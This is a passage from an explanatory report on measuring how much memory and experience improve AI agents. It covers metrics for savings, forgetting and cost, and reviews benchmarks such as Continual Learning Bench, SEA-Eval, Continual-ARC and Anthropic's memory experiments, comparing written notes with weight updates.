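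Suppose the control uses 40 percent of its budget, and one job in four is the first of its kind. If those first jobs also use 40 percent, an agent with perfect memory uses 40 percent on a quarter of the jobs and nothing on the rest, so U* is 10 percent. An agent that uses 31 percent has saved 9 of the 30 percentage points that memory could have saved, so L = 9 / 30 = 0.30. L is 0 for an agent that keeps nothing, and negative if memory made things worse. L can exceed 1 if experience also helps the agent use less of the budget on first encounters, because the definition of perfect memory leaves that out.

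L is unreliable when there is little to learn. If a strong model uses 6 percent of its budget without memory and would use 5 percent with perfect memory, a change of half a percentage point moves L by 0.5. The same problem arises when few tasks recur.

### Familiar tasks and unseen tasks

L comes from the period in which the agent is still learning, and it doesn't show whether the agent has memorised particular jobs or become better at the work in general. To find out, Lenton and colleagues freeze the agent's memory at the end of that period and give it two tests. One contains fresh instances of tasks it has already met, such as a new invoice from the awkward supplier. The other contains tasks it has never met, such as chasing a late payment. Each test question starts from the same frozen memory, so the agent can't learn from one question to the next. For either test the saving is:

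`S = (U0 − U) / U0`

If the control uses 40 percent of its budget on familiar tasks and the agent uses 20 percent, the agent's saving is 0.50 as a share of the control's use. If they use 50 and 45 percent on unseen tasks, the saving is 0.10, and this is the transfer.

A large saving on familiar tasks but none on unseen ones means the agent has kept specific facts or procedures. This may be all an accounts office wants, but the benefit will stop growing once the agent has seen most of the office's recurring jobs. Large savings on both kinds of task suggest the agent has learned something general, which could be a better way of checking its work or merely how to use the office's software. If neither test shows a saving, either the agent failed to store, retrieve or apply the lesson, or the jobs had nothing in common for it to learn.

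A saving that appears only on unseen tasks is unusual enough to check for a mistake. The familiar tasks may have been so easy that the control left no room for improvement, or the "unseen" tasks may have resembled something in the agent's notes. The result can also be real, if consolidation deletes the details of individual jobs but keeps a useful general method. A negative saving on unseen tasks suggests that the agent is applying a lesson too widely, such as by sending every supplier's invoices to the same manager.

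A share can make a trivial change look important. Lenton and colleagues point out that an agent that goes from using 2 percent of its budget to 1 percent halves its use but saves only one percentage point, whereas an agent that goes from 100 percent to 90 saves ten points and still uses nearly all of its budget. Testers should report the change in percentage points alongside the share.

### Stability and speed

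Learning a new lesson can damage an old one, for instance when consolidation merges the exceptions for two suppliers. To measure stability, the tester saves copies of the memory at intervals and tries old tasks again with each copy. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is One Score Enough?*, calculate two quantities from such tests, each averaged over the old tasks:

`backward transfer = score with the later memory − score with the memory held at first meeting`

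`forgetting = best score reached in between − score with the later memory`

Backward transfer and forgetting can give different results. Suppose the agent misroutes the supplier's first invoice, gets it right when retested ten jobs later, and gets it wrong again after thirty. Backward transfer is zero, because the agent ends where it began. Forgetting is one, the maximum, because the agent learned the rule and then lost it. An average over the whole period would show a middling result.

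The forgetting measure can be too high when each task is scored only as right or wrong, because it compares the last result with the best of several, which may be lucky. An agent that succeeds at random half the time, and whose memory never changes, has a 7 in 8 chance of at least one success in three tests but a 1 in 2 chance of success on the last. Its average forgetting is the difference, 0.375, although it has forgotten nothing. Testers can reduce this error by running each task several times per copy, or by subtracting the forgetting they measure when the memory stays the same.

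If an agent still fails a task when retested immediately after updating its memory, the new note was useless from the start, and there is no reason to look for later damage.

Speed can be defined as the number of tasks an agent needs to reach half its final gain. An agent that ends 12 points above its control and first reaches a 6-point gain after 40 invoices has a speed of 40. Speed means little without the final gain, since an agent may level off after 10 invoices with a gain of only 2 points.

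In *Agent Plasticity*, Singh, Bakhtin and colleagues (2026) measure learning speed by its cost in dollars. They have agents play board games and revise their own tools and notes between rounds, then fit a smooth curve to performance in separate test games against the cost of learning so far. The curve gives the cost of reaching half the total rise. Their headline figure is the gain per dollar up to 90 percent of the rise, set to zero if that gain is under ten points. The agents that learned fastest were not the ones that reached the highest scores. Claude Fable 5 had the highest fitted score but gained 57 points per $1,000, against 298 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The fitted curve can only rise, though, so it smooths over collapses. Claude Opus 5's play at Go dropped sharply in the last round after it made an error in building a tool, and the curve doesn't show that drop.

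### Net gain

Memory costs money at every stage. The agent uses the model to write notes, consolidation uses it again, and every note that enters the context adds to the price of that job. The net gain is:

`net gain = value of the memory gain − cost of writing, consolidating and reading memory`

Suppose an agent handles 1,000 invoices a month, and memory reduces the number it misroutes from 120 to 70. If each misrouted invoice costs $6 of staff time, the firm saves $300 a month. If writing the notes costs $40, consolidating them $60 and reading them $90, the net gain is $110. If a misrouted invoice costs only $3, the firm loses $40 a month. These figures are invented, and they leave out the wages of anyone who reviews the notes, which could easily exceed everything else.

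Costs vary widely between methods. In Continual Learning Bench, using GPT-5.4, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons cost $62.80 per run, while keeping the plain history in the context cost $18.40 and produced more than twice the gain. Any comparison of costs should count the text processed by the memory system as well as by the agent, as *EvoMemBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does.

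Singh and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons don't separate the value of experience from that of the extra computing an agent uses to develop its tools. In the invoice example, memory costs 19 cents per invoice, so a tester could let the memory-off agent spend the same amount checking each answer a second time. If that fixes as many mistakes as memory does, the firm doesn't need the memory.

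### How three benchmarks define learning

Published benchmarks use words such as "gain", "transfer" and "stability" for different things, so their results can't go straight into the formulas above.

*AgentCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares task sequences designed so that part of an earlier solution, a piece of evidence or a way of working can be reused later with ordinary sequences that don't guarantee any reuse. The ordinary sequences hardly distinguished good memory designs from poor ones. A disappointing result may therefore reflect the choice of tasks, since an agent can't gain from memory if earlier tasks are unrelated to later ones. Designing the sequences for reuse also makes the main test favorable to memory. Tests on separate, held-out tasks often showed little gain and sometimes a loss.

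Asawa and colleagues use the memory-off control directly. They accept a task only if agents start well below the maximum, its problems share some hidden structure, and earlier problems provide information that helps with later ones. Their "stability" is the memory gain on the first problem after the environment changes, before the agent has had any feedback on the new version, so it tests whether old lessons help in changed conditions. Dong and colleagues instead test whether the agent can still do the old task. An agent might do well on one measure and badly on the other.

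Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *SEA-Eval*, watch the number of tokens an agent uses as it works through a sequence of five tasks. There are three kinds of sequence:

- Repeat and vary (R1 → R2 → R3 → A2 → A3): the agent does the identical task three times, then two versions with a detail such as a file name or website changed.
- Interrupt and repeat (A1 → B → C → D → A1): three unrelated tasks separate two attempts at the same one.
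- Interrupt and vary (A1 → B → C → D → A2): the agent returns to a changed version after the interruption.

An agent that saves tokens only on exact repeats has probably memorised an answer. If it also saves tokens on the changed versions, it has kept a method, and if the saving persists after the interruption, the agent can still find that method after doing other work. The researchers can also load the memory with 20 irrelevant skills beforehand to test whether they interfere. An accounts office could copy the design by giving the agent one supplier's invoices, with a few payroll queries in between.

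SEA-Eval compares each later attempt with the agent's first attempt, and its main results include no run of the later tasks with memory off. This baseline is reasonable for exact repeats, because the agent starts with an empty memory and the task doesn't change. It is weaker for changed versions of the task, because their difficulty may differ. On exact repeats, GenericAgent, the strongest learner in the test, went from an average of 199,000 tokens on the first attempt to 64,000 on the third, a saving of 68 percent. On the changed versions it used 96,000 and then 140,000, an average saving of 41 percent. But four of the five agents used more tokens on the second changed version than on the first, so the second may have been harder, and the first changed version may have been easier than the original. Finding out how much of the 41 percent came from memory would require running those same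 versions with memory off.

SEA-Eval describes its stability scores as measuring performance after an interruption, but the listed values match the change between the second and third attempts in the uninterrupted sequence. The scores also treat zero change as ideal, so GenericAgent lost marks for cutting its token use by another 19 percent. The interrupted sequences are more informative. After the interruption, GenericAgent typically needed 35 percent fewer tokens for the same task, while another agent, OpenClaw, needed 22 percent more for a changed version. Jiang and colleagues add that vendors charge less for text a model has recently processed, which makes some agents' consumption look lower than it is.

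| Benchmark | Comparison | What counts as learning | How it checks old skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentCL, by Shu and colleagues | Sequences with deliberately reusable parts against ordinary ones | Better results on later tasks that can reuse earlier work | A second pass through the tasks |
| Continual Learning Bench, by Asawa and colleagues | The same system without its history, task by task | Higher reward than the control | Gain on the first problem after a change |
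| SEA-Eval, by Jiang and colleagues | The agent's own first attempt | Fewer tokens for the same or a similar task | A return to the task after three unrelated ones |

### Three thresholds for a noticeable effect

Whether memory makes an agent "clearly" more capable depends on where one draws the line, and there are three sensible places to draw it.

The lowest threshold is statistical detection, which requires that the margin of error around the memory gain exclude zero. Whether a gain passes depends on its size and on the number of tasks in the test. For an agent that succeeds 70 percent of the time, reliably detecting a rise to 74 percent takes about 2,000 tasks in each condition if the runs are independent. Detecting a rise to 90 percent takes about 60. Pairing each task with its own control usually reduces the number of tasks needed.

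A supervisor will only notice a larger effect, because she sees a limited amount of work and has other things to do. If the agent handles 50 jobs a week and fails on 15 of them, chance will commonly move the number of failures up or down by three. She will notice a fall to five but not a fall to 13. A firm could set the threshold for a noticeable effect at a halving of the corrections she makes each week. She can't tell what caused the change from her impression alone, so the firm still needs to compare the results with the control.

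The most demanding threshold is the improvement from one model generation to the next. The tester runs the old and new models without memory on the same tasks, subtracts the old model's score from the new model's, and checks whether memory raises the old model's score by at least that much. This threshold is relevant to whether memory will change what deployed agents can do, because a firm can usually get the newer model's improvement by waiting.

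Two hypothetical agents show how the verdict can reverse. Agent A had a large test and a small effect, while agent B had a small test and a large effect. In both cases the next model, without memory, scores ten points higher than the current one.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Test | 2,500 tasks per condition | 20 tasks per condition |
| Success without and with memory | 70% and 74% | 60% and 80% |
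| Detectable? | Yes: 4 points, give or take 2.5 | No: 20 points, give or take 28 |
| Visible to a supervisor at 50 jobs a week? | No: failures fall from 15 to 13 | Yes, if the estimate is right: from 20 to 10 |
| As large as a model generation? | No: less than half | Yes, if the estimate is right: twice as large |

An evaluator could truthfully report that memory significantly improves agent A's performance and that the test found no significant effect for agent B. Yet agent B is the one that might change how the office works, so it would be sensible to run a bigger test on it.

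In Continual-ARC, one model needed about a quarter less feedback on familiar puzzles when it had memory, and the margin of error clearly excluded zero. During the learning period, the model averaged about 2.2 wrong answers or requested examples per solved puzzle, compared with 2.8 without memory, a difference a supervisor could easily miss.

Results from Wang and colleagues allow a rough comparison between adding memory and using a better model. On one set of questions about long conversations, DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 32 percent correctly without added memory and 52 percent with the memory system Mem0. Gemini-3-Flash answered 83 percent correctly without added memory. Adding memory therefore raised the score by 20 points, while switching to the better model raised it by 51. The comparison is rough because the two models come from different companies. The memory also lasted for only one session,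 so these numbers don't measure what memory built up over months of work would add.

Singh and colleagues' results for NetHack, a dungeon game, come closer because they cover two successive Claude models. As Claude Opus 5 accumulated tools and notes, its average score rose from about 1,500 to 1,900, but that rise was too small to be reliable. Claude Opus 5.5's score rose from about 2,000 to about 6,000. The upgrade alone therefore added about 500 points. Memory added slightly less than that to the older model's score and about eight times as much to the newer one's. A firm that tested only the older model and decided to rely on upgrades would have missed most of the gain that memory could bring after the next upgrade.

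## Reading the results of tests with written memory

In tests, written memory has produced anything from no gain to more than half of the improvement that was still possible. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. In *The components of agent memory*, published on 6 November 2026, Anthropic tested Claude models with fixed weights on database questions, a video game, a company's documents and legal work. A summary on a Korean forum for AI developers, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기 (feat. Anthropic)* (박정환, 2026), warns against merging the results into a single ranking, because the models, data and grading differed between experiments. Comparing the experiments is still useful for seeing where memory helps.

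### Database questions with and without notes

The database task comes from Continual Learning Bench, in which Asawa and colleagues had agents work with cryptic table names. 机器之心's *会做梦的AI，记性反而更好？* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of Anthropic's study, explains the procedure. Claude queried the database to answer a question, was told the correct answer, and could then write a note. Each question began in a new session, and only a folder of notes carried over. The control was the same model without memory.

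IT之家 and 박정환 give the average scores below. The last two columns are calculated from them, taking 1 as the best possible score.

| Model | Without memory | With memory | Memory gain | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.564 | about 0.82 | about 0.26 | about 60% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.644 | 0.833 | 0.189 | 53% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.655 | 0.838 | 0.183 | 53% |

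Turning on memory improved the score on this task far more than choosing Opus 5.5 over Sonnet 5.5. Opus 5.5 scored 0.011 higher than Sonnet 5.5 without memory and 0.005 higher with it. Memory raised each model's score by more than 0.18, over 16 times the larger of those two differences.

These two models are closely related, so a small difference between them isn't surprising. Memory added about 0.26 to Opus 5's score, whereas upgrading to Opus 5.5 without memory added only 0.091. The older model with notes therefore beat the newer one without them by about 0.17. On this task, memory passes the most demanding of the three thresholds set out earlier, an improvement as large as a new model brings. The result also counts against the expectation that a newer model without memory will overtake an older one with it, at least over a single upgrade.

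The size of the gain is less certain than a figure with three decimal places implies. If each model answered the benchmark's 40 questions once, with each answer marked right or wrong, the margin of error on Opus 5.5's gain would be about 0.19 either way, slightly more than the gain itself. Repeating the runs or comparing scores question by question would narrow that margin. Three models also gained similar amounts, which would be unlikely if memory did nothing. But the 0.005 difference between the two newest models' scores with memory is far too small to show that one is better than the other.

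It is also unclear what kind of learning produced the gain. According to 机器之心, most of Opus 5's notes included a rule for answering, the evidence that the rule was right, answers to earlier questions, and warnings about mistakes to avoid. A stored answer helps when a later question is nearly the same, while a rule about what a cryptic column contains could help with many different questions. Separating their effects would require a test in which the notes kept the rules but not the answers. Testing the agent on a second database would show whether anything it had learned was useful beyond the first.

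This task suits memory unusually well. Every question concerns the same database, so a lesson soon becomes useful again. The agent always receives the correct answer, and it can't look up what the table names mean. In Asawa and colleagues' own tests, a simple notepad produced a much smaller gain, less than a fifth of the possible improvement. Those tests used older models and a different set-up, so comparing the two results doesn't show how much of the larger gain came from better models and how much from a favourable task.

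### Stronger models and better instructions

The notes give some idea of what newer models did differently. To learn from a wrong answer, an agent has to record the failure, guess the cause, test the guess and write down a rule it can use again. 机器之心 reports that Sonnet 4.6 got as far as guessing and filled its folder with scattered files of untested explanations. Opus 4.7 gathered its notes into one reference document and began to mark which facts it had checked. Sonnet 5 labelled answers as confirmed after grading and wrote corrections for the wrong ones. Opus 5 was the first to complete all four steps, and both 5.5 models also completed them.

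Recording an untested guess can be worse than writing no note, because a later session may treat the guess as fact. After the first returned invoice, the invoice agent might write, "Department head rejected this, perhaps because the amount was over the limit." That explanation is plausible, but if nobody tests it, the agent may start sending large invoices from every supplier to someone else.

Some of the older model's weakness was easy to fix. Sonnet 4.6 read its notes before answering less than half the time, whereas Sonnet 5 did so unprompted in nine cases out of ten. When the researchers told Sonnet 4.6 to read the folder first and to test its explanations, its score rose from 0.364 to 0.641, by Lorica's figures. That gain of 0.277 came from the instructions alone, and it was larger than the gain Opus 5.5 got from having memory at all. A firm that tested Sonnet 4.6 with its default instructions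 could easily have decided that memory was of little use, when the problem was that the model often didn't read its notes.

Sonnet 5.5 scored 0.644 with no memory, about the same as the 0.641 that Sonnet 4.6 scored with notes and the improved instructions. On this task, two model upgrades made up for everything the older model could gain from its notes. Anyone who skipped memory and waited for the upgrades would have had worse results in the meantime, and would still have missed the further 0.189 that memory added to Sonnet 5.5.

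Adding instructions can reduce the gain from memory. The researchers also tried specific rules one at a time, and when they told Opus 4.7 and Opus 5 to record only failures, both models lost most of their memory gain. This is probably because confirmed answers are useful too. If the invoice agent records only mistakes, it will keep a note of the invoice that went to the wrong person but nothing about the unusual route that worked. According to 机器之心, Anthropic currently tells its strongest models to save a note when somebody asks or when something is clearly worth keeping, and lets them decide the rest. A tester should therefore try at least two sets of memory instructions before attributing a poor result to the memory, and should repeat the comparison after changing the model.

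Stronger models seem to gain more from memory, up to a point. Sonnet 4.6 needed prompting to get through steps that Opus 5 completed alone. From Opus 5 to Opus 5.5, however, the gain fell from about 0.26 to 0.18, while in the earlier NetHack results the same upgrade made the gain from experience much larger. These findings are compatible because a score on database questions has a maximum, whereas a NetHack score can keep rising for a very long time. With memory, all three models in the table finished between about 0.82 and 0.84, perhaps because they have to answer the first questions about any database, and the first after a change to it, before the notes contain anything useful. If the score with memory can't rise much further, each better model will appear to benefit less.

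### Why single runs of a game prove little

The most widely repeated result of Anthropic's study comes from *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which a player crosses a map and earns badges by beating opponents. Each model started with a folder it could read and write. Qubit reports that after roughly 10,000 steps, the older model, Sonnet 3.7, had written almost a million characters in 413 files across 225 folders and earned one badge. Fable 5 had written about 43,000 characters in ten files and earned four badges.

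The folders differed in content as much as in size. Sonnet 3.7 often created a new file for a battle, an object or a character. The game kept changing, so these records went out of date, and the model spent more and more of its time on them. At one point, it created six files and deleted nine over 17 steps without making a move in the game. Fable 5 mostly left out anything the screen would show anyway, such as its money and position. It saved plans, routes and rules it had worked out for itself.

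The comparison can't show whether fewer notes make a better player, because the models differ as well as the notes. Fable 5 is far newer and might have earned four badges with an empty folder, and Sonnet 3.7 might have earned only one however tidy its notes were. Running each model without memory would have shown how much the folder contributed. Giving Fable 5 the 413 files, or Sonnet 3.7 the ten, would have tested the claim about note-taking more directly.

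Each model also played only one game, as Thomas points out in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*. Each of the ten thousand steps starts where the last one ended, so they are not independent samples. A single wrong turn or lucky battle can waste or save a thousand steps. We can't tell from one run how much the number of badges would vary if the same model started again. Opus 5.5 later finished the game with a small set of notes, but that result also comes from a single run.

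One of Fable 5's notes shows how a similar problem can affect an agent's own learning. After seven failed attempts to catch a Magikarp, one of the easiest creatures to catch, the model changed the timing of its button presses and succeeded at once. It then saved a rule to change the timing after three or more failures. Catching depends partly on chance, so a success on the eighth try is weak evidence that the timing mattered, and the rule may be a superstition. An accounts agent could likewise save a rule about Fridays because two invoices happened to be approved quickly on a Friday.

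The test of the corrected note is a better experiment because both versions used the same model and starting folder. To reach the next city, Claude had to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from west to east. It used a building near the western entrance as a landmark, but its notes placed the building on the eastern side. When Claude left the building, it concluded that it had already passed the mountain. In one version, it dropped three times down a one-way ledge to the road it had come from, then retreated to the previous city and never got across. In the other, Anthropic first ran a dream on the folder, a review that compared the notes with the session log, found the mistake and rewrote the entry. Claude then went back into the cave and reached the city on the far side in just under 2,000 steps.

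The sequence of events is quite convincing evidence that the false note caused the trouble, because the model's mistakes followed from it. It is much weaker evidence of how often a dream would help. If each version had a 50% chance of getting across, the corrected one would succeed and the other would fail a quarter of the time by luck alone (0.5 × 0.5). The researchers also ran the review on a folder they knew contained an error. To find out whether regular consolidation is worthwhile, they would need to review many ordinary folders and count the errors the reviews remove and introduce.

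### When an agent could look the facts up

Anthropic's experiment with company documents tested memory against a stronger control, one that could search. The documents were about 350,000 files, containing some 420 million tokens, from Stainless, a software company that Anthropic acquired in May 2026. Over 128 sessions, agents running on Opus 5 read the files and built a wiki, adding and merging pages and checking claims against the originals. The researchers then asked 25 questions and measured the share of the grading criteria that each answer met.

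As the number of sessions grew from 2 to 128, the share of criteria met by an agent that had only the wiki rose from 13 to 48 percent, or about six points per doubling. An agent with only a search tool met 53 percent, slightly more than the agent with the finished wiki. An agent with both met 61 percent. But search combined with the very early wiki had already reached 54 percent, so nearly all the work of building the wiki added only seven points for an agent that could search. The search tool could evidently find most of what the wiki contained.

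An eight-point gain over search alone is also hard to be sure of with 25 questions. If the wiki's effect had a standard deviation of 25 points across questions, the margin of error would be about ten points either way. That standard deviation is an assumption, but a smaller spread would be surprising because some answers depend on a single fact and others on several documents.

The combination also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question. Whether this saves more tokens than building the wiki used depends on how many questions people ask. If each of the 128 building sessions used a million tokens, an invented figure, it would take 6,400 questions to break even. A busy support department might reach that number in weeks, but a small legal team might never reach it. The calculation leaves out the work of keeping the wiki up to date and the value of better answers.

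Anthropic also tested wikis on legal documents, where their benefit depended heavily on the kind of question. In one test, more than half of the 24 questions about a merger required information from several files, and many needed judgement or arithmetic. Claude met 87 percent of the criteria with the wiki, compared with 73 percent with search alone. In another legal task, where the fact needed for credit was usually in a single file, the wiki didn't clearly help. The wiki apparently helps by connecting facts in advance, which a search for one passage can't do.

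A wiki can also be longer than its sources. From ten documents totalling 115 kilobytes, Claude produced 68 pages totalling 203 kilobytes, so an agent using the wiki potentially had more to read than one using the originals. In a task about contracts, several agents wrote to one shared table at the same time and overwrote each other's entries, and the resulting brief covered only 41 of the 57 facts the graders wanted. Claude then studied the failures and rewrote the instructions for building the wiki, so that one agent wrote a separate page for each contract and quoted its terms exactly. Lorica reports that the rebuilt wiki captured all 57 facts. But these were the same contracts whose failures had shaped the new instructions, so the score is better evidence that diagnosing a fault helps than that the method would work on another acquisition.

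A less formal result from software work supports the same conclusion. In *Agentics*, theahura (2026) writes that agents got "zero performance benefit" from searching their old sessions when they had other sources of context. Automatically extracting lessons from the sessions also did little unless a person was involved. The post doesn't describe a full experiment, but theahura's company had built a product around stored sessions, so it had reason to hope for the opposite result. The result fits Amodei's argument that a programming agent needs little experience of a company because it can read the code. If the finished code and its documentation already record a decision, the conversation that led to it may add only the abandoned alternatives.

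In EvoMemBench, a broader comparison of 15 memory methods, Wang and colleagues found that keeping the original text in a long context remained hard to beat. Search methods did well when the task was to find knowledge. Saved procedures and long-term memory did better when the agent had to carry out a task with the same structure as its past experience. No method was best in every setting.

The researchers also report that memory helps most when the context is insufficient or the task is difficult. That makes sense, since an agent that already has what it needs in its context has little use for a note. But some of the apparent effect of difficulty could come from how the test defines it. For one set of 884 tasks in 120 groups, the researchers labelled groups easy, medium or hard by how the model scored without memory. Groups average only about seven tasks, so some will have been labelled hard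 because the model was unlucky. Those groups would tend to score better on a second run even without memory. A tester can avoid this by running the model twice without memory, using one run to sort the tasks and the other as the control.

Revising old information was much harder than keeping it. In a test within one session, some facts changed as the agent read. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 65 percent of the simpler questions about these facts correctly from the plain text. It scored lower with all nine memory methods tested, reaching 54 percent with the best one. *The State of Agent Memory* (Bronsdon, 2026) cites a study in which an agent that only added to its notes scored 0.21 after facts changed, compared with 0.31 for an agent with no memory.

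### When work recurs and mistakes get corrected

An agent that can't look something up has to learn it from the results of its work, which requires feedback and a later chance to use the lesson. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026), a benchmark by the CLE Team, resembles office work more than most benchmarks do. More than 50 specialists wrote its 120 tasks, which come from 89 professional roles. Each task is a series of five assignments in the same job, and the agent must pass one to reach the next. The team designed later assignments to reuse things from earlier ones, such as skill with a tool, a user's preferences, the conventions of a profession or the files the agent had produced.

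The team tested 17 combinations of model and harness, with weights frozen and notes kept from task to task. In one setting the agent had a single attempt at each assignment, while in the other an agent that failed was told what was wrong and could revise its work once. The second setting raised the median combination's pass rate by 5.3 percentage points, or about 32 of the 600 assignments.

Agents kept their notes in both settings, so the 5.3-point gain measures the value of feedback and a second try, not the value of having memory. Much of that value may come from agents recovering from mistakes within the same job. The ladder also enlarges the effect, because an agent that barely passes the second assignment gets to attempt the third. Feedback may also have led agents to write notes that helped on later assignments, but this comparison can't separate that from the other effects.

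The best combination, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of all assignments and finished 23.3 percent of the ladders. The team takes these low figures as evidence that sustained learning is difficult for current agents, but they don't show whether any learning took place. An agent that learned nothing and had a steady 75 percent chance of passing each assignment it reached would get almost the same results. It would finish about 24 percent of the ladders (0.75⁵) and pass about 46 percent of the assignments, because every failure shuts off the rest of the ladder. An agent that learned a lot while the assignments got harder could also produce these scores.

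The benchmark can be used to test this, because an evaluator can start a ladder at any assignment and supply the files it needs. The evaluator could start a fresh agent at the fourth assignment with those files but no notes, and compare its results with those of an agent that worked through the first three. The experienced agent would have results only for ladders where it reached the fourth assignment, so the fresh agent should attempt those same ladders. To avoid favouring the ladders that the experienced agent found easiest, the evaluator could instead let both agents attempt the fourth assignment of every ladder, regardless of the result on the third.

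EvoLink-Bench, the benchmark with the Reset, Frozen and Evolving conditions, has controls better suited to the question. Chen and colleagues ran five agent frameworks on three underlying models and scored 19,635 task slots, covering office work, long conversations and automated research. Later tasks could depend on facts, decisions or files from earlier ones, sometimes after a long interval or a run of unrelated work. No framework was consistently best, and retrying fixed only a limited share of failed tasks. Updating the stored memory did not necessarily improve later work.

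The researchers separately tested whether agents learned knowledge they can put into words, such as a user's preference or a rule about reports, and whether they developed the ability to do a task, such as analysing data, through practice and feedback. Improvement in the first did not guarantee improvement in the second. This is roughly what we would expect from Lee's argument about tacit knowledge, but it doesn't prove his explanation, because practical tasks also have more steps at which a good lesson can be lost before it affects the result.

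Repetition matters in most of these tests. The database questions return to the same tables, and Wang and colleagues found that saved procedures helped when they matched the structure of the new task. Shu and colleagues' results with ordinary task sequences, which did not guarantee reuse, also suggest that repetition matters. For an office, the number of jobs an agent has done is therefore less informative than how often its jobs resemble earlier ones. An agent that has processed 5,000 invoices from 40 regular suppliers has had many chances to apply what it learned, while one that has handled 5,000 unrelated complaints may have had few.

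The invoice exception meets most of the conditions for a large gain. It recurs with every bill from that supplier, nobody has written it down, and a model as strong as Opus 5 should be able to record it properly. But the agent may not get reliable feedback. In the database task, it receives the correct answer after every question, whereas in the office the department head may forward the invoice to the right manager without telling the agent. To judge whether database results will carry over to an office, an evaluator should start by counting how many mistakes lead to a correction that the agent receives.

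### Short tests, tidy tasks and interested testers

Even the longer sequences in these studies are short compared with a job. The original database task has 40 questions, and a ladder in Continual Learning Exam has five assignments. An agent handling 1,000 invoices a month would pass 40 before the end of its second day. In a longer test, memory could look better because the agent would have time to collect rare exceptions, or worse because a larger store is harder to search and more of it will be out of date. Qubit suggests checking the notes that an agent uses often or that are likely to go stale, because reviewing everything repeatedly would cost too much. The right frequency for these checks will depend on how fast a workplace changes, and a 40-question test can't establish it.

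The tasks also define success unusually clearly. A database question has a correct answer, and Continual Learning Exam grades its assignments against 16,125 criteria written by specialists. In an office, two managers may correct the same report in opposite directions, and the agent then has to decide which correction to remember. Benchmarks omit many of these conflicts because nobody could grade them fairly. But real workplaces also contain far more unwritten facts than most benchmarks do, which gives an agent more to gain from memory. It is hard to say which effect is larger, so lowering the benchmark figures by a fixed amount would be a guess.

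Anthropic makes the models, the harness and the memory feature that it tested, and it chose the tasks, so it has a reason to show memory at its best. But it also reported the oversized wiki, the lost contract terms and the legal task with no clear gain. The company's earlier announcement of its context management features claimed a 39 percent improvement on an internal test from combining memory with context editing, which removes old tool results from the context. Context editing alone gave a 29 percent improvement, so adding memory accounted for only about ten of the 39 points.

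The database result would be the easiest to check, because Continual Learning Bench is public. An independent group could run Opus 5.5 several times with and without notes, report the spread, and add a condition in which the agent is shown the correct answer after only one question in five. If most of the 0.18 gain remained, that would be good evidence that notes can help where people correct an agent only occasionally. If the gain disappeared, the laboratory result would be a poor guide to how much notes help in nearly any office.

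## Comparing written notes with changes to the model's weights

Those tests kept the model's weights fixed, so they can't show whether the agent would have improved more if the same experience had been used to change the weights. Patel expects that it would. Testing this requires giving both methods the same tasks and counting the feedback each one uses in the same way. Lenton and colleagues screened roughly two hundred benchmarks and methods before building Continual-ARC, and found that earlier work had made only parts of this comparison.

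### How a deployed model's weights change

Weight learning starts with episodes, which are records of finished jobs. For the invoice agent, an episode would contain the invoice, the decision to send it to the department head, and her reply. Someone then has to turn each episode into a training signal that the training software can use to adjust the weights. Imitation learning needs a better answer to copy, such as "send this to the manager", and makes the model more likely to give that answer in the same situation. Reinforcement learning needs only a score, such as 1 if the recipient accepts the invoice and 0 if she returns it. Scores are easier to collect but carry less information, since a returned invoice rules out the department head but leaves everyone else in the firm as a possible recipient.

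The update can change every weight in the model, or it can leave the model frozen and train an adapter, a small set of added weights. The usual kind of adapter is LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Transformer compares it to a sticky note in a cookbook, which can change a recipe but can't turn the book into a motorcycle repair manual. An adapter is easy to undo because removing it restores the original model exactly. Undoing a change to all the weights requires a saved copy of the old model.

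Training on invoices can also damage the model's handling of payroll queries. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the new training overwrites weights that an old skill depended on. The standard remedy is to mix old records in with the new ones. Before releasing the updated model, the firm should also run it on a fixed set of old jobs and reject it if it does worse than the current version. If it passes, it replaces that version, and the jobs it goes on to do supply the next batch of episodes.

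A note can help with the very next invoice, while a weight change has to wait for the whole cycle to finish.

### The design of Continual-ARC

Each puzzle in Continual-ARC is a grid of coloured cells, and the learner has to produce the grid that results from applying a hidden rule. One rule, for example, draws diagonal lines from each coloured cell across a larger black square. The learner can submit up to eight wrong answers, is told only whether each answer is correct, and can ask for up to eight worked examples. The feedback budget described earlier is therefore 16 units, and a learner that solves a puzzle after three examples and one wrong answer has used 25 percent of it.

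The learning period has 200 puzzles, eight for each of 25 rules. Each rule appears in bursts separated by gaps of up to 141 puzzles. Software generates a new grid every time, so a stored answer is useless. The learner sees a label identifying the rule, which makes remembering easier than in most offices, where an agent must notice for itself that a job resembles an earlier one. The two tests that follow use four new puzzles for each familiar rule and 100 puzzles with unseen rules. Every result has a control with memory turned off.

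Most of the experiments used two models whose weights anyone can download, the small Qwen3.5-9B and the much stronger GLM-5.3 Flash, in a harness called prime-agent. To test weight learning, the researchers trained an adapter for Qwen to imitate GLM in this harness. They also built two simple systems for comparison. One stores every worked example the model pays for and shows it again for free when the rule returns. The other, a program library, has the model write a program for each rule, tests the program on the examples, and runs it automatically when the rule returns.

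The table shows how much less feedback each method used than its control, as a share of the control's feedback. A dash means the researchers did not run that combination.

| Method | Qwen, familiar rules | Qwen, unseen rules | GLM, familiar rules | GLM, unseen rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harness as shipped | −0.01 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Harness with guidance to save one program per rule | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.74 | 0.07 |
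| Stored examples | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.44 | −0.02 |
| Program library | 0.65 | 0.03 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| Changed weights | 0.57 | 0.29 | – | – |

### Why notes often failed on familiar rules

With its normal instructions, Qwen's harness saved nothing. GLM's saving of 0.12 could have been chance, though its average over three complete runs was a more convincing 0.25. That was still only about half of what GLM saved when old examples were replayed automatically.

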